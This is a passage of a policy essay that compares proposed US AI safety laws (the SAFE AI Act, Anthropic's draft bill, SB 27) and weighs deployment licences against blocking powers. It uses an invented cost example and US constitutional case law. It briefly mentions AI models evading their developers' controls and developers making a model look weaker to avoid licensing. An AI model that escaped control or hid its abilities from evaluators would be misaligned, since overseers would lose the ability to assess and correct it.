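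The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally as well as before release. It would therefore cover dangers that a deployment licence misses. The bill would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which would give it power over development too.

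*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power would start almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, developers may have replaced their current models several times.

Anthropic's draft starts from the opposite presumption. The company circulated it privately in Congress until Politico obtained it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack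 or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge.

The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as Anthropic's draft, 50 people and $1 billion, but it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk rather than an imminent one. The word "imminent" could matter far more than the death toll. In the running example, a class of models that really is dangerous has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a million deaths. The possible toll is 20,000 times the threshold and the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, yet a judge might well find that a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening this year is not imminent. The German court in *Kalkar* held that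 the worse an accident would be, the less likely it may be. A fixed requirement of imminence does not adjust for severity in this way.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates also attacked the draft and that Anthropic promised to revise part of it. Requiring officials to go to court does protect developers from an official who wants to punish a company for its politics, and a legislator could keep that protection while replacing "imminent" with a test that accounts for the size of the harm.

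### Delays that nobody has to approve

SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would impose a "deployment lag" on very large developers. A developer that had just finished a model could sell it to customers straight away, but for a set period could not use it to automate its own AI research. A deployment licence does the reverse. It keeps the model from customers but lets the company go on using it for research. SB 27 would therefore be more useful to a legislator who fears that AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow, while a licence would be more useful to one who fears that terrorists will use a model sold to the public.

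According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Besides the lag, it would cap the share of their computing that goes into frontier research. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027, though the bill leaves the length of the lag and the level of the cap blank. From July, the state's emergency services office could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum amount of computing for safety work.

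Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms deserve particular attention. They point out that smaller models are exempt, and that a new model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can probably already outperform the older, larger models that developers could still use during a lag of several months. A developer could also leave the research to a start-up and benefit from the results. Independent checks on how companies divide up their computing would start only in October 2028. Even without the exemption for small models, they fear the slowdown would be too small and come too late. They think the bill might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic.

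*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a waiting period that works like the lag. One clear advantage of a fixed wait over a licence is that nobody has to apply, so no official can show favouritism or lose an application. But the wait is the same however worrying the model is, and the developer can't shorten it by proving that the model is safe.

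### One licence and the four questions

Suppose the legislator adopts a simple deployment licence, under which nobody may release a frontier model until an official has seen its evaluation and approved it. In the running example, this licence costs $5 billion a year and removes 30 per cent of a 1 in 1,000 annual risk. To judge it, she needs to know what makes up that cost.

Developers release 20 models a year, and evaluating them costs $50 million. Suppose officials refuse three of the 20, and each refusal costs $400 million in lost benefits, or $1.2 billion in all. The other $3.75 billion comes from an average wait of 75 days, at a cost of $50 million a day across the industry and its customers.

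**Legitimate aim.** Preventing mass death from an engineered disease is important enough to justify limiting a company's freedom to trade. "Safe AI" would be too vague an aim for a duty to test, and even more so for a licence, because an official could then refuse a model for almost any reason.

**Suitability.** The licence reduces the risk only if officials refuse some dangerous models that developers would have released and attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. Both conditions are plausible for biological weapons. A deployment licence does much less about a model that escapes its developer's control, since the model may escape before the developer applies for a licence.

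**Necessity.** The closest alternative to licensing is a blocking power. Developers send their evaluations to an official and may release the model unless the official blocks it. Several bills would let the government stop models without requiring a licence for each one. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that combines a blocking power with a duty of care.

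If officials block the same three models, the blocking power costs $1.25 billion a year, because the other 17 never have to wait. But some orders will arrive too late. Suppose this loses a sixth of the protection, so the blocking power prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year where the licence prevents $3 billion. Under the lenient Canadian reading of necessity, the licence is probably unnecessary, because the blocking power provides five sixths of the protection for a quarter of the cost. A strict judge would find the licence necessary and move on to the last question.

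The comparison changes for a model that anyone can download, because a blocking order is useless once many people have copied it. Officials have to act before release. A licence would give them time to do so, but so would a waiting period. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the merger have to go to court. A developer could likewise notify the government before publishing a model and then wait a few weeks for an objection.

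**Balancing.** The duty to evaluate already removes a tenth of the risk, so the licence adds $2 billion of expected safety a year. The three refusals cost $1.2 billion, leaving $800 million, which is enough to cover the cost of 16 days of waiting. This licence takes 75 days, so it fails the balancing test. In this example, delay costs more than the refusals.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

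An official can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or refuse a harmless one, and a rule that makes one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common.

Suppose that, on average, two of the 20 models a year are dangerous. They account for all $10 billion of expected harm, or $5 billion each. Refusing one doesn't prevent all of that harm, because an attacker may find another model or the danger may arise inside the company. If refusing a dangerous model prevents 40 per cent of its expected harm, the refusal is worth $2 billion. Any refusal costs $400 million, so the official should refuse a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above one in five.

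Suppose that, after evaluations, she thinks 14 of the models each have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, three each have a 12 per cent chance, two each have a 40 per cent chance, and one has a 70 per cent chance. The burden of proof determines which of them she refuses.

| She refuses if the chance of danger is above | Models refused | Harmless models refused, on average | Dangerous models approved, on average | Yearly gain before delay and testing costs |
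|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 4.1 | 0.1 | $1.3 billion |
| 20% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | $1 billion |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 2 | Nothing |

In the first row, the developer has to prove that its model is almost certainly harmless. In the third, the government has to prove that the model is more likely dangerous than not, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit. Both rules do worse than the one in the second row. In the last row, the government has to prove danger with near certainty, so every model gets a licence and licensing achieves nothing except delay.

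The best threshold depends on how deadly the disaster would be and how much refusing the model would cost. If the disaster would be ten times as deadly, the regulator should refuse any model with more than a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and most of the burden of proof would fall on the developer. If refusing a particular model would cost $1 billion because hospitals need it, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A statute that fixes one burden of proof for every model will therefore lead to wrong decisions about some of them, though it is much easier to apply and harder to abuse.

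Officials may not follow the threshold. An official who approves a model will be publicly blamed if an epidemic follows, but if she refuses one that would have found a cure, the patients who die will never know. This gives her a reason to refuse too often, which critics of drug regulators have complained about for decades. Companies press for approval by lobbying and warning about China, and it isn't obvious which pressure would be stronger. The statute could at least require the official to publish the likely losses from each refusal, including losses to people other than the applicant.

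### What American courts would require

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A company that already holds a licence plainly has property to lose, but whether an applicant does depends on the statute. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have a legitimate claim to it, not merely a hope of getting it. A developer would have a stronger claim if the law required officials to approve every model that met the standards than if it let them decide as they pleased.

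*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out the balancing test for how much process the government then owes. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Court weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government and the public. It decided that a chance to respond in writing beforehand was enough, as long as he could have a full hearing later.

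A legislator can use the same reasoning to decide whether to let developers appeal. Of the three models that officials refuse each year, 1.5 are harmless on average. If appeals reversed a fifth of these mistaken refusals, they would save $120 million a year, while three hearings at $2 million each would cost $6 million. But each dangerous model that judges released would have a net cost of $1.6 billion, so releasing one in 20 of them would cancel the whole gain. Appeals are worth having if the people who hear them understand the evidence, which is a good argument for a specialist panel.

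In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer, John Barchi, after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, but found that it had to offer a prompt one afterwards. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act could probably survive a due process challenge on similar terms. Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it blocks anything, which gives developers more protection than due process seems to demand.

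The outcome of a free-speech objection is less predictable. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must leave the final decision to a judge who acts promptly. A licensing rule that made the developer prove its case and set no deadline would fail all of these requirements.

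Whether free-speech limits on licensing apply depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician's encryption code was speech and that the government could not require him to get a licence before publishing it. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the court issued a new one. Bernstein had written his code for other mathematicians to read. A frontier model consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads, so its developer has a weaker claim to protection, though the model's answers look much more like speech.

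Much would depend on the grounds for refusing a license. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without the safeguards from *Freedman*, because the permits had nothing to do with what people planned to say there. An official who asks only whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen could argue that she is regulating what the model does, though a developer would reply that the help consists of words. An official who could refuse a model because its output included opinions about the president would almost certainly, and rightly, lose in court.

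### Capture and concentration

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. When an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits Anthropic for offering a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

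Mowshowitz argues that California's new bills, including SB 27, don't favour large companies. Their serious restrictions fall only on frontier companies, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good reply for today's small firms, but a weaker one for a company that is about to become large. A newcomer that has spent all its money on one model and needs a licence to sell it would earn nothing during a 75-day wait, while its established rivals went on selling their older models. The wait would only inconvenience a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it might put the newcomer out of business and leave the market with fewer competitors.

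The legislator could reduce this harm by giving priority to developers' first applications. She should be more reluctant to exempt newcomers from licensing, since an inexperienced company may be more likely to release a dangerous model by mistake.

Licensing also concentrates power in the government. An official can abuse that power without formally refusing anyone, because hinting that an application might take longer is often enough to pressure the applicant. Appeals don't help much, since there is no decision to appeal. A deadline for deciding applications would help, because the official can't threaten delay once it has passed.

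A deployment licence could widen another gap in power, between AI companies and the rest of society. If officials refuse to license a model but the company may still use it internally, the company keeps an ability that its customers and competitors can't get. That may be better than releasing the model if it helps people make pathogens, but worse if it gives its owner an enormous advantage in business or politics. The SAFE AI Act avoids part of this problem by covering internal use.

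### Models beyond the licence's reach

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that restrictions on models make brittle defences applies especially strongly to licensing. A refusal that works gives complete protection, but that protection may end overnight. Suppose officials refuse a dangerous model in January, and in July a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download. From July onwards the refusal protects nobody, but customers still can't use the refused model. If a year's refusal costs $400 million, the second half of the year costs $200 million and brings no benefit.

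A legislature can forbid American cloud companies from offering the unlicensed foreign model, which would keep it from most ordinary customers. But the attackers the licence was supposed to stop can still run downloaded copies on their own machines.

A temporary refusal can still be worthwhile, because health agencies and DNA suppliers can use the six months to prepare. But a state that refuses licences and neglects its other defences bears the burdens of refusal without making use of the delay. If downloadable models were only a week behind, even a well-prepared state would gain little from refusing, and the legislator should spend money on screening and vaccines instead.

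### Making a licence lighter

The simplest way to make a licence less burdensome is to require it for fewer models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a high threshold of danger, and an evaluation can show which models reach it. After developers test the 20 models in the running example, 14 have only a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the law lets developers release these immediately and requires a licence only for the other six, the cost of waiting falls from $3.75 billion a year to about $1.1 billion. Officials still refuse the same three models, so the public is just as safe.

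That almost makes the licence worth having. It now costs $2.3 billion more than evaluation alone and provides $2 billion more in safety benefits. If officials also had to decide within 30 days, and took all 30, the extra cost would fall to $1.65 billion, and the licence would be worth having even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

After subtracting costs, the improved licence is worth $1.3 billion a year, only slightly more than the blocking power's $1.25 billion. These figures are invented, and a difference of $50 million is too small to base a policy on. The choice depends on how often a blocking order would come too late. A legislator who cares about liberty should prefer the blocking power for models that stay on the developer's own computers, but the case for the licence is much stronger for dangerous models that anyone could download.

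This kind of trigger gives developers a reason to make a model look weaker than it is, so that it doesn't need a licence. The law would therefore need independent evaluators. It would also need a penalty for hiding an ability, set higher than what the developer saves by avoiding the wait for a licence.

A deadline is useful only if missing it has a consequence. If unanswered applications were refused automatically, officials could let them expire without explanation, but automatic approval could let a dangerous model reach the public because of a staff absence. The legislator could make approval automatic but allow officials to ask a judge for one extension, supported by specific evidence of danger. This is close to what *Freedman* requires of film censors, so it would also help the law survive a free speech challenge.

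Decisions should expire as well. A refusal could lapse after six months unless officials renewed it, and they could not renew it if an equally capable model was already free to download. An approval could last longer, but officials should be able to reopen it if someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. Withdrawing a licence from a product that millions of people already use does more damage than refusing it at the start, so officials should need better evidence to withdraw a licence than to refuse one.

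Finally, the licensing system itself could expire after, say, three years. By then Congress would know how many models officials had refused, how long applicants had waited, and whether downloadable models had made the refusals useless. A deadlocked Congress might let a good law lapse, but the legislator can guard against that by letting only the licence requirement expire. Developers would still have to test their models and show officials the results.
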